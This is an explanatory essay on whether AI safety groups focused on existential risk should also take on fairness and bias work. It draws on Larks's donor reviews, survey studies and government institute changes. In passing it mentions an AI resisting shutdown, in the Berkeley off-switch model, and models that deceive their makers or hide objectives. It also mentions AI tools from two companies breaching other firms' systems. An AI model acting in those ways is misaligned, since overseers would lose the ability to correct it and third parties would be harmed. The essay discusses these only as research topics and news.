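# Should AI safety organizations focused on existential risk also work on fairness and bias?

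## The question and how Larks's charity reviews raised it

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Some people in the field work mainly on existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its potential. They worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Such a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and people might no longer be able to correct it or turn it off. Here, an existential-risk organization means a charity, institute or research group whose stated main purpose is to reduce this danger.

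The technical side of that work can look remote from any product on sale. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, for instance, modeled a robot that has an off switch and does not know exactly what its owner wants. When the owner reaches for the switch, the robot takes this as evidence that shutting down is best, so under some conditions it has no reason to resist. The researchers hope that a far more capable machine built on the same principle would also accept correction.

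Fairness and bias work concerns AI systems that treat groups of people unequally, for example in hiring, lending or criminal justice. The unequal treatment often starts with the data a system learns from. The AI Now Institute in New York studies the social effects of AI. To address this data problem, its *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) proposes that developers keep better records of how they assemble and maintain training data, and that social scientists search existing datasets for blind spots and biases.

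Writers often call bias a near-term issue, along with privacy, self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons, because society already faces these problems or soon will. They call risks from AGI long-term. Many people who work on bias reject the near-term label. The AI Now Institute describes bias problems as "long term and structural" and thinks that technical fixes alone will not remove them. The long-term label is equally open to question, since risks from AGI are only as distant as AGI itself. People still use the two terms mainly because everyone recognizes which camp each refers to.

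The question is whether organizations focused on existential risk should also spend their limited staff, money and attention on fairness and bias. Someone can value fairness work and still doubt that these organizations should do it. Skeptics fear dilution, meaning that an organization does less work on existential risk when it takes up other problems. Supporters hope fairness work will serve as a bridge, bringing allies, recruits, institutions or shared research problems that later help against existential risk. Larks, a pseudonymous donor whose giving depended on the answer, argued the skeptical side in a series of annual charity reviews.

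### How the reviews worked

Larks published six reviews of AI safety organizations, for 2016 to 2021, on the discussion forums where many of the field's donors and researchers meet. Larks wrote them for donors who had already decided to focus on AI risk and wanted to know which group to support, and compared the job to GiveWell's evaluation of global health charities and a securities analyst's evaluation of companies.

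Larks read the papers that each organization had produced over about twelve months, wrote a paragraph on most of them, and compared the output with the organization's spending. Nobody can measure how much a paper lowers the chance of extinction the way GiveWell can count years of life saved or an analyst can count profits. Larks therefore relied on judgment, and admitted in 2017 to having once again failed to turn charity selection into a science. Comparing output with budgets was still useful. In 2017 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small group that studies several kinds of catastrophe, spent roughly $117,000, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that does mathematical research on AI safety, spent about $1.9 million. Larks decided to make significant donations to both, and singled out how productive the smaller group was on so little money.

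Larks also estimated how urgently each organization needed money. He divided its cash and pledged grants by its budget for the coming year, which gave the number of years it could operate without new funding. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley in 2016, had about $3.9 million at the end of 2020 and planned to spend $2.2 million in 2021, enough for around 1.8 years. Larks considered reserves of much more than eighteen months a reason to donate elsewhere, though not a decisive one.

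Each review ended with Larks's own donation decisions, written in rot13, an easily decoded cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Larks encoded them so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

Larks also sent draft entries to many of the organizations, giving them a chance to correct mistakes. In the final review, Larks warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organization in it, having by then accumulated many such conflicts, some of them confidential.

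No edition followed for 2022. In a later forum comment, Larks explained that the reviews had become a huge and somewhat painful amount of work, and that it was never clear how many people they helped. Readers upvoted them, but also upvoted posts that took much less effort. Some donors told Larks that the reviews had been useful, in some cases years afterward and generally without saying how much difference they had made. The high point was a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, but Larks knew of nothing specific that Suleyman had done as a result. The reviews' effect on donations is therefore unknown. They are still relevant to the present question because they show an informed donor applying a rule about focus to real organizations, year after year, and giving reasons.

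### How the criterion developed

The first review, for 2016, has no rule about near-term issues, but it does have a test that could lead to one. Larks asked whether AI researchers with no interest in safety would have written each paper anyway, and gave more credit to papers they would not have written. Larks also warned that the Future of Life Institute, which was then distributing a $10 million gift from Elon Musk, tended to fund shorter-term projects than a donor worried about existential risk might choose.

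The 2017 review has no general rule either, though one remark comes close. Larks gave little credit to papers that make present systems safer in some local way without addressing the big problems, reasoning that such papers probably hasten unsafe human-level AI. That objection does not obviously apply to an audit of a lending algorithm, because an audit makes no system more capable.

Larks introduced the criterion in 2018, above short entries on three topics that people often present as AI safety: autonomous cars, unemployment and bias. Larks did not generally think it important to support organizations or individuals working on such issues "unless there is some direct read-through to AGI safety." The term "read-through" comes from finance, where it describes what one company's results imply for another, and here it means the direct relevance of near-term work to the safety of AGI.

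This rule does not exclude all work on present-day systems. Just before stating it, Larks described two research strategies. One is to make current machine learning safer, in the expectation that AGI will grow out of it and because current systems give researchers feedback on their ideas. The other is to reason directly about superintelligent machines. Larks was unsure how to weigh one against the other. So a project could deal only with the AI of 2018 and still pass, provided that its results would carry over.

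Larks applied this test to a CHAI paper in the same review. The paper examined how easily an outsider could reconstruct a hidden model from the explanations it gives. It found that questions about how the output would change if an input changed reveal more than questions about the output alone. The work was motivated by demand for AI systems that account for their decisions, and Larks did not think this very important. But Larks gave the paper credit because its result could help in working out what people value, where it is hard to ask people many questions and each one has to reveal as much as possible. Instead of repeatedly asking people whether they would pull a lever, a system could ask which factors would make them more likely to pull it.

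In 2019 Larks cut the three entries to a single paragraph. Larks was now "generally sceptical" of attempts to connect existential risk with near-term issues, and called worries about algorithmic bias essentially political. Larks no longer explicitly stated the condition about read-through, but a trace of it remains in the concession that bias has at least some connection to value learning, the problem of getting an AI system to learn what people value from data, feedback or behavior. Larks also began to attach searchable tags to papers, including one for short-term work.

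The 2020 review kept that paragraph almost unchanged and added three more. In them, Larks argued against using near-term issues to introduce people to existential risk and against some of the policies that follow from those issues. Larks also argued for taking seriously the possibility that near-term issues crowd out existential risk. In 2021, Larks gave the discussion its own heading, "Capacity building VS tolerating poor epistemics?", and conceded that near-term work might create governance institutions that later prove useful.

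In 2018 Larks mostly asked whether a given piece of research would help with AGI, which a reader can try to judge from the papers. By 2021 the question had become how near-term work affects the credibility and institutions of the movement around the research, and reading papers is a much weaker guide to that.

### What the criterion did to ratings

Larks was harshest on the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Jaan Tallinn, Martin Rees and Huw Price founded in 2012 and which covers many risks besides AI. In 2016 Larks complained that CSER had no published research on its website. After papers appeared, Larks found their subjects eclectic in 2018 and too wide-ranging in 2019, and worried both times that this made the center less effective. The coded conclusion for 2019 was that CSER's research was not focused enough to justify donations for work on AI risk. A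 year later Larks conceded having been quite harsh in the past and thought CSER's productivity and focus had both improved significantly.

CSER lost a donation in 2019 because its research was broad in general, and the lists of papers do not support reading this as a penalty for fairness work. None of the eleven pieces Larks summarized under CSER's name that year is about biased algorithms. They include studies of animal feed, debt after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, climate negotiations, and what investors with shares in everything ought to want. The 2020 list, which went with the better rating, does contain a paper on AI in the pandemic that takes up fairness and privacy, as well as a submission to the European Commission largely on near-term rules. This lends some support to the general idea that a scattered program puts off a donor with one goal, but it is little evidence about fairness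 in particular.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge and closely linked to CSER, is a better test. It works mainly on near-term issues, with some long-term research, and does not exist chiefly to reduce existential risk. Larks covered it anyway, choosing only the papers that seemed most relevant to AI safety. Even after that selection, five of the eight papers summarized for 2020 are tagged near-term. One deals with people who stop paying attention to the automated systems they supervise, and another with the habit of depicting AI as white. The tag was not a judgment of the work, since Larks also put it on papers from other groups, including the Future of Life Institute's case against autonomous weapons. But the Leverhulme entry has no budget, no estimate of reserves and no advice on donating, and the center does not appear in Larks's donation decisions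 for 2019 or 2020.

Larks admired CHAI but still applied the criterion to it. In the 2018 review, Larks described CHAI's work outside existential risk as generally less important, but allowed that some of the solutions might be reusable for AGI. In the 2019 conclusion, Larks counted CHAI's large cash reserves and the considerable share of its work on near-term issues against a donation, but decided to give again because there were few other ways to fund technical safety research. The 2020 entry praises CHAI's contact with mainstream academic research but lists as a drawback that not all of its output is about existential risk. In the coded conclusion, Larks repeated the worry that academic institutions may get "distracted," but announced a significant donation anyway.

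Near-term work thus lowered CHAI's rating, though good technical papers could outweigh it. Larks never said how much it lowered the rating. In the 2020 review, Larks describes the choice of which papers to cover as subjective and imperfectly consistent, based on asking "does this seem relevant to the task at hand." Another donor with the same goal could apply the same rule and rank the organizations differently.

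Larks also looked for a way to fund academic research without funding the distractions that came with it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) provides university groups, including CSER and CHAI, with things that universities make difficult, such as hiring an engineer or an assistant at short notice. In 2020 Larks liked this strategy because it could strengthen academic research, which brings standing and mainstream connections, while keeping to a mission that might be lost with direct grants. Larks knew little about BERI's new head and thought the group was close to a one-person operation, but expected to donate, and noted that the money would indirectly support CSER. Larks had considered CSER too unfocused for a donation in 2019, but BERI paid only for help with the relevant projects.

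Larks based all these ratings on papers and mostly excluded outreach, partly because papers are easier to measure and partly because Larks was convinced that progress would come from persuading AI researchers with good technical work, not from popular or political campaigns. When CSER reported events at the UK parliament and a series of workshops in 2019, Larks did not know how to value them. Larks had faced the same difficulty in 2016 with the Future of Life Institute. Larks considered consensus-building its main achievement, as it had persuaded many leading AI researchers to sign an open letter on safety. Larks thought it plausible that the institute deserved part of the credit for the field's new respectability, but could not tell how much.

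This is a serious limitation for the question of fairness work because it makes such work look less valuable. Suppose an existential-risk organization spends half a year on a joint project with fairness researchers and gains two papers on hiring algorithms and a dozen new allies. In a review like Larks's, the papers count as output with little relevance to AGI, the salaries count as spending, and the allies do not appear unless they go on to write safety papers of their own.

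## Whether fairness work weakens an organization's focus

Larks's rule assumes that fairness work has a downside for an existential-risk organization. Larks never set out the reasons in one place, but five appear in the reviews and the comments under them. Together they make up the dilution argument. First, staff and money are limited, so fairness work displaces work on existential risk. Second, other people already fund fairness work, so the hours moved to it add little that wouldn't be done anyway. Third, taking up fairness work puts off some people whose help matters and attracts others whose help does not. Fourth, fairness work leads to some harmful policies. Fifth, AI companies can point to their ethics work whenever someone raises existential risk, which lets them sound responsible without addressing it.

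None of this requires anyone to think that bias is harmless. Two readers, Joshua and Aaron, agreed that it was a problem in the comments on the 2018 review. Larks had written there that most discussion of bias came from people annoyed that machine learning systems learn from data and not from the writer's own moral views. Joshua found this very dismissive. Aaron asked whether anyone had produced even a rough estimate showing that bias was a large and tractable enough problem to deserve investigation. Aaron thought that bias was bad and that someone should work on it, but that it already got plenty of coverage outside effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources. Many of Larks's readers belonged to that movement. Joshua replied that they agreed. Joshua had not meant that the movement should take up bias, only that Larks seemed to think bias "isn't a problem at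 all," and that this was wrong.

A donor can argue that bias is not an organization's job without taking any view on how bad bias is. Larks's description of bias worries as "essentially political" is closer to saying that bias is not a problem, which is a claim about what happens to people who apply for loans and jobs. The description is partly right, because people who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether a lender should approve equal shares of two groups or hold everyone to one cutoff, and no dataset will settle that. But an auditor can count how often a lending model turns down people from each group who have the same record of repaying loans. If the rates differ, some people are losing loans that others with the same record receive, whatever anyone's politics. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, defends the scientific standing of such work, as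 do the researchers whose letter is covered in Tech Policy Press' *Researchers defend the scientific consensus on bias and discrimination in AI*. They were answering the Trump administration, not Larks, and their case does not affect Aaron's position.

### What displacement costs

The argument that fairness work weakens an organization's focus depends mostly on the premise that it displaces core work. Some arithmetic shows how much fairness work would have to help core work to make up for that displacement. Suppose a hypothetical group spends a share f of its budget on fairness work. Each dollar of that work does a fraction r as much to reduce existential risk as a dollar of core work, so r is zero if studying hiring algorithms contributes nothing to the safety of AGI. The fairness work also raises the output of the core work by a fraction b, through allies, recruits or better access to officials.

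If the whole budget went to core work, call the output 1. After the split, core work yields (1 − f)(1 + b) and fairness work yields fr. The group breaks even when the two add up to 1, which happens when

b = f(1 − r)/(1 − f).

If an organization spends a fifth of its budget on fairness (f = 0.2) and that work has no direct relevance (r = 0), b has to be 25%, because four-fifths of the money must now produce as much as all of it did before. If fairness work is half as useful as core work (r = 0.5), b has to be 12.5%. At 5% of the budget, a gain of a little over 5% is enough even when r is zero. At half the budget, with r still zero, the remaining core work would have to produce twice as much per dollar.

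The formula treats every dollar of core work as equally productive, which is probably too harsh on fairness work. A group that funds its best projects first gets less from the last fifth of its budget than from the first. If that last fifth produces only a tenth of the output, b needs to be about 11%, not 25%. The formula can also be too lenient on fairness work. A group of six that moves its best researcher to the fairness project loses more than a sixth of its output.

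The calculation changes considerably when somebody else pays. Suppose a foundation that funds only fairness research offers the group an earmarked grant worth a fifth of its budget. Core spending stays the same, and total output is 1 + b + 0.2r. Any positive b or r now leaves the group ahead, and with r at 0.5 it could lose a tenth of its core output and still break even. It might well lose some, because a grant rarely covers the director's attention or the hours that senior staff spend supervising. If r is zero and those distractions cut core output by 5% with no offsetting gain, the project makes the group worse at its main task. This formula also assumes that the grant is extra money. If the foundation would have given the same amount without conditions, the original formula applies, with the grant counted as part of the budget.

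Experiments on whether one concern about AI displaces another have so far dealt with public attention, and they test the reverse worry, that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

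The existential-risk headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both the first and the third study. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study they raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, but in the third study this effect was weaker and was not significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. The strongest evidence against the claim in the paper's title comes from the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger third study found no such drop. In the third study, which measured capability, likelihood and impact, people rated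 AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of which headlines they had seen.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites these experiments to support the view in its title. That view seems about right for public concern, at least after one reading of five headlines. People can become more worried about both problems at once, but the time a researcher spends on one is not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are what an existential-risk organization would be giving up.

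### Whether others already pay

Aaron's position rested on neglectedness, the idea that an extra dollar does more good where few people are spending. Aaron said that in 2018 large technology firms and media companies paid much more attention to bias than to the alignment of future systems. Since then, in the United States at least, money and goodwill for fairness work have shrunk. According to The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention*, President Trump has cut hundreds of science, technology and health grants that touched on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). In 2025 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and ten other technology companies. The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025) reports that the investigation partly targeted their past efforts to "advance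 equity" in AI, which gives companies that once advertised their bias teams a reason to keep quiet about them. Existential-risk work, meanwhile, had grown. By 2021 Larks thought many of the nonprofits were well funded and an increasing amount of the best work was happening inside AI companies.

So the gap that Aaron described has probably narrowed. This matters to a donor who values both kinds of work, but much less to one who cares only about existential risk. The break-even formula counts only benefits to existential-risk work, so it does not include how neglected fairness is. Neglect could still affect the result indirectly, because fairness researchers who have lost their grants might be more grateful allies, which would raise b. Even a donor moved by the cuts could do better by funding a group that has lost its funding and knows how to audit a hiring system than by asking mathematicians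 who study AGI to learn.

### Recruits, policies and corporate ethics

Larks opposed using near-term issues as an introduction to existential risk, partly because it seemed somewhat disingenuous and partly because of who would respond. In the 2020 review, Larks worried that it would put off people who could see that the near-term concerns were bad. In 2021, Larks added that it might attract grifters. The evidence was a single paper, whose authors rejected a precautionary approach to AI because they found the arguments about unemployment weak. Larks reasoned that the authors would have found it harder to dismiss precaution altogether if those arguments had been less common.

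That is a fair warning about bad arguments, but the example is about jobs. It would count against fairness work only if the evidence of discrimination were as poor as Larks thought the evidence on unemployment was. Any field that becomes fashionable attracts grifters. Larks complained in the same reviews that money and respectability had drawn low-quality papers into AI safety itself, many of which amounted to telling a machine to learn ethics.

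It is also unclear whom near-term issues put off. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 study of how to talk to the public about AI, tested messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk performed worst of all the themes in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilize people. This weakens the idea that near-term issues drive people away in general, but it does not show that fairness attracts them, since neither of the most effective themes was bias. Larks was also mainly interested in persuading AI researchers, who may react quite differently from the public.

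Larks's example of harmful policy was privacy law, in particular the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and HIPAA, the American law on health records. Larks thought such rules had made many good things much harder, including tracking the pandemic. Even if that is true, privacy and fairness are separate causes that sometimes conflict. An auditor comparing how a system treats ethnic groups needs to know people's ethnicity, and European privacy law restricts the use of that information. The AI Now Institute's proposal that developers keep better records of their training data would not hinder disease tracking. Larks also distrusted efforts to get governments to regulate AI research for safety's sake, because researchers might see such efforts as ignorant opposition to progress. The objection is therefore to careless regulation, which an existential-risk organization could promote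 even if it did no work on fairness.

Larks presented the point about corporate answers, the most speculative of the five, as speculation read elsewhere. Companies might use ethics work as a kind of greenwashing, responding to warnings that their systems could one day escape human control by saying that they take AI ethics very seriously and are working on privacy. Critics on the other side make the reverse accusation, that companies talk about extinction to avoid talking about discrimination. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, a philosophical analysis from 2025, assesses that reverse accusation by asking whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it distracts anyone.

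Larks's version does not do very well on the same questions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that recent corporate communications show strong concern about immediate harms that affect the company's brand. Companies could therefore cite this concern to make the reply that Larks feared. But they are concerned because scandals drive away customers, and they would be concerned whether or not a safety charity studied bias. The charity could make matters worse by lending its name to a company's ethics program, but it could also use its knowledge of fairness to explain why that program does not answer the question about control. Since the subpoenas, an American company that defends itself by citing its equity work also risks trouble with Congress.

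### Two governments take fairness out of their safety institutes

Britain and the United States both set up public AI safety institutes that included fairness in their work, and both dropped fairness in 2025. The UK opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In the announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government said the institute would cover risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. It also promised tools that could analyze training data for bias.

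On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its staff would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech," and its focus would be "clearer than ever." Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that his department was handling bias through other programs, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was among those alarmed by the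 change.

This is weak evidence that fairness work had been diluting the institute's focus, though the government seems to have accepted that argument by giving severe risks to one body and fairness to others. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change," and its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that the focus had been on security from the start. If they were right, bias had taken up little of the staff's time and dropping it freed little. The announcement included no staffing or spending figures that would show whether they were. Politics may have mattered as much as efficiency, since ministers ruled out bias and freedom of speech together, days after the American vice president, JD Vance, had called in Paris for less AI regulation.

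The institute did keep the work that existential-risk donors care about most. Kyle warned in his letter that risks could come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the institute's first grant program, which offered up to £200,000 per project for research that included oversight and control of highly capable systems. By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had become part of the Cabinet Office, with a mission to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

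The American case was rougher. The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, and by February 2025 Fortune (2025) was reporting that it might be gutted. In March, according to Smith, who cites Wired, NIST removed "AI safety," "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners and told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" instead. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the center toward "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." In July, Michigan Public (2025) reported, the White House announced plans to remove references to diversity,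 equity and inclusion, climate change and misinformation from federal AI safety guidelines.

The administration was plainly hostile to fairness work, so an organization that takes it on risks partisan opposition. But fairness may not explain why safety work suffered too, since an institute that had never mentioned fairness might have been treated the same way. NIST struck out "AI safety" along with "AI fairness," and there were other reasons for hostility to both. Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations," and Fortune linked the threatened cuts to Trump's general dislike of his predecessor's policies.

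Much of the security work continued after "safety" was dropped from the institute's name. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said at the time that the new center continued the institute's core mission under another name. In May 2026 NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the institute's research consortium, but it restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Another of the consortium's six groups has "Bias Effects" in its title, but its purpose is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. The problems it lists are misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack.

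In August 2026, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, the administration finalized voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had still not published the testing framework, so outsiders could not judge how demanding it was. The administration had deleted the phrase "AI safety", but it was now testing for one of the dangers that safety researchers had warned about. It had shown no similar shift on fairness. For a charity that wants to work with federal agencies, visible fairness work is a liability under this administration, though it could become an asset under another.

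## Whether fairness work builds useful alliances and institutions

Fairness work could be worth the effort for an existential-risk organization if it brought in enough outside help. Supporters hope for three kinds of help. People might enter the field because they care about bias and stay to work on larger risks. Governments might create rules and regulators for present harms and later use them to address greater ones. And two groups that campaign together might win what neither could win alone. One of these benefits could occur without the others. For example, a law on hiring software could create a capable regulator without drawing any researchers into AI safety.

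### The case for joining the two kinds of work

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the split between the near-term and long-term camps a mistake. Both worked at Cambridge, where Cave led the Leverhulme Centre and ÓhÉigeartaigh had helped establish the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that people who worry about the long term have a practical reason to pay attention to the short term, because research directions, policies and collaborations that begin now could significantly affect what happens later. People who work on immediate problems could in turn use the long-term camp's forecasts and contingency planning.

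Oliver Habryka, who helped run a fund for long-term causes, objected that much of the argument depended on counting unemployment and autonomous cars as long-term issues. Larks agreed in the 2019 review. Larks thought those issues resemble privacy and bias only because they are near-term issues too. The resemblance is therefore no evidence that a biased loan model has much in common with a machine that resists being switched off. The objection doesn't undermine the practical reason, since a regulator can outlast the issue it was created for, whether or not the next issue is similar. Larks also suggested a kinder reading, that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh were trying to make the two camps allies, not to prove that they already were. If so, their effort should be judged by whether alliances followed.

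In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone proposed replacing the single division between near-term and long-term research with four dimensions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its impacts arrive, how certain those impacts are and how extreme they are. A study of how today's hiring algorithms will affect inequality over fifty years deals with present technology and distant effects, so neither "near-term" nor "long-term" fits it well.

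Larks doubted that anyone needed the paper's four dimensions. Larks argued that labels exist to summarize, and had not yet seen a confusion that the dimensions would clear up. The paper's motivating example was the computer scientist Oren Etzioni's misreading of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Larks replied that Etzioni would have come closer to the truth by trusting the "long-term" stereotype.

That seems right about people, who fit the two labels well enough. But the dimensions are useful to a research director choosing among projects. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* warns that bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in far more extreme global inequality. If that inequality were permanent and drastic enough, it would count as an existential risk. An organization that took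 the warning seriously would have a reason to study lock-in, but not to audit one bank's loan model.

In the same 2019 review, however, Larks wrote that a DeepMind paper presented a natural link between near-term and long-term safety concerns. The paper used diagrams of cause and effect to separate what an AI system has an incentive to observe from what it has an incentive to control. Larks had objected to links that depended on how someone had sorted the examples.

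In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose an "incompletely theorized agreement," a term from legal theory for when people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, two judges can strike down the same fine, one because of precedent and the other because of a principle about rights. Similarly, a bias researcher and an AGI researcher could both support a law that lets outsiders test AI models, the first to find discrimination and the second to find signs that a model deceives its makers. The issues don't have to resemble each other, and neither researcher has to accept the other's view of what matters most.

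When a bias researcher and an AGI researcher support the same policy for different reasons, their agreement lasts only while both sets of reasons favor that policy. If companies offered to open their models only to bias audits, the bias researcher might accept, and the AGI researcher would then lose an ally.

### Recruits

The claim about recruits could be tested directly by following people whose first work on AI concerned bias and counting how many moved on to existential risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and recorded who wrote each one. Their data could support a rough version of this count, but they used it to study collaboration between researchers rather than moves between fields.

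The study classifies 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers as "mixed." It assigns this label by matching papers against lists of safety and ethics keywords, and a single paper with terms from both lists is enough. The label therefore doesn't show whether an author moved from one subject to the other, which subject they started with, or whether they care about extinction.

Publication counts provide slightly more evidence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but the conferences also grew, so the share of ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three conferences devoted to ethics.

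So safety research grew very fast without visibly passing through the places where fairness researchers meet. Its steepest rise came between 2023 and 2024, so ChatGPT's success is a more likely cause than outreach about bias. These counts do not track individuals, so some of the new authors may still have come from fairness work. Not everyone who writes a safety paper has taken up work on existential risk, either. Silva found only 28 papers whose main subject was control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

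An organization can also recruit more directly. MIRI, the mathematical research group in Berkeley, helped run four-day workshops for computer scientists who might be interested in AI risk. Larks reported in 2019 that these had led to hires at MIRI and elsewhere. To be the better way to recruit, a program on bias in hiring algorithms would have to bring in more suitable people per dollar than such workshops, and there is no sign yet that one would.

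### Institutions

Larks was more open to the idea that near-term work builds useful institutions. In 2019 Larks thought that the Future of Life Institute's campaign to ban autonomous weapons might help build the capacity to ban other technologies that take control away from people. Larks did not consider faked video and audio a very important subject, but saw some value in a paper on it because the paper could encourage careful publication habits that would also apply to AGI research.

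Bias regulation could work in a similar way. To enforce a rule against discriminatory hiring software, a regulator needs the legal power to demand documents and inspect models, and staff who can understand them. Those powers and staff would also help it deal with a more dangerous system. The bias tests would help less, because comparing rejection rates across ethnic groups does not teach an inspector how to detect hidden objectives in a model.

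CSER and Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, were among many contributors to the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. Larks thought the guidelines were full of banal statements about matters like non-discrimination and could find no mention of existential risk in them. The EU's AI Act turned out better for people worried about advanced systems. The European Commission's 2021 draft concentrated on particular uses, such as screening job applicants and scoring credit. The law the EU adopted in 2024 kept rules of that kind and added duties for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, including a duty to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

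The AI Act is probably the best example of an institution that began with present harms and then took on larger ones. Lawmakers widened its scope during drafting, so campaigners had to be involved at that stage to ask for this, but they did not need to have studied fairness issues such as credit scoring.

In November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in California to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on state laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The case tests whether older laws, written to protect consumers and competitors, can also be used to prevent extinction.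 It is only weeks old, and a court may well decide that the laws don't apply.

Some safeguards against extreme risks developed without any help from fairness work. The largest AI developers publish frameworks that describe which model abilities would require them to add protections. Silva reports that these frameworks converge on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most contain nothing comparable for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions, and Nvidia's framework sends cases of "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an independent ethics committee. The frameworks are voluntary, so they are no substitute for a regulator, but they show that developers did not need to build fairness rules before adopting safeguards against extreme risks. Similarly, Britain's AI Security Institute kept its work on severe risks after ministers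 removed bias from its remit.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, they argue that human rights violations can erode democracy, that a weakened democracy cannot coordinate, and that a society that cannot coordinate will fail to deal with existential threats. They think this path to collapse is about as plausible as one through misaligned AI, and that people concerned with the far future neglect it because it is hard to model.

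That is a reason for someone who cares only about extinction to protect elections and courts. It is a weaker reason to study bias, because all three steps have to hold. If each step had a one-in-three chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three holding would be about 4%. Those numbers are invented, and arguments about misaligned AI also have several uncertain steps. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that empirical research is needed to show whether such risks are neglected.

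### Alliances

An ally can help a great deal when a decision requires a majority. Suppose 28 members of a 100-member legislature care most about present harms from AI and 25 care most about existential risk. Neither bloc can pass a bill alone, but a bill that serves both gets 53 votes. If five of the 25 dislike the fairness provisions enough to vote against the bill, it gets 48 and fails. Such defections are a real danger where fairness has become a partisan issue, as it has in Washington.

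The two blocs might not cooperate. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but some researchers sharply criticized it, arguing that it dwelt on speculative risks and ignored the harm AI companies were already doing.

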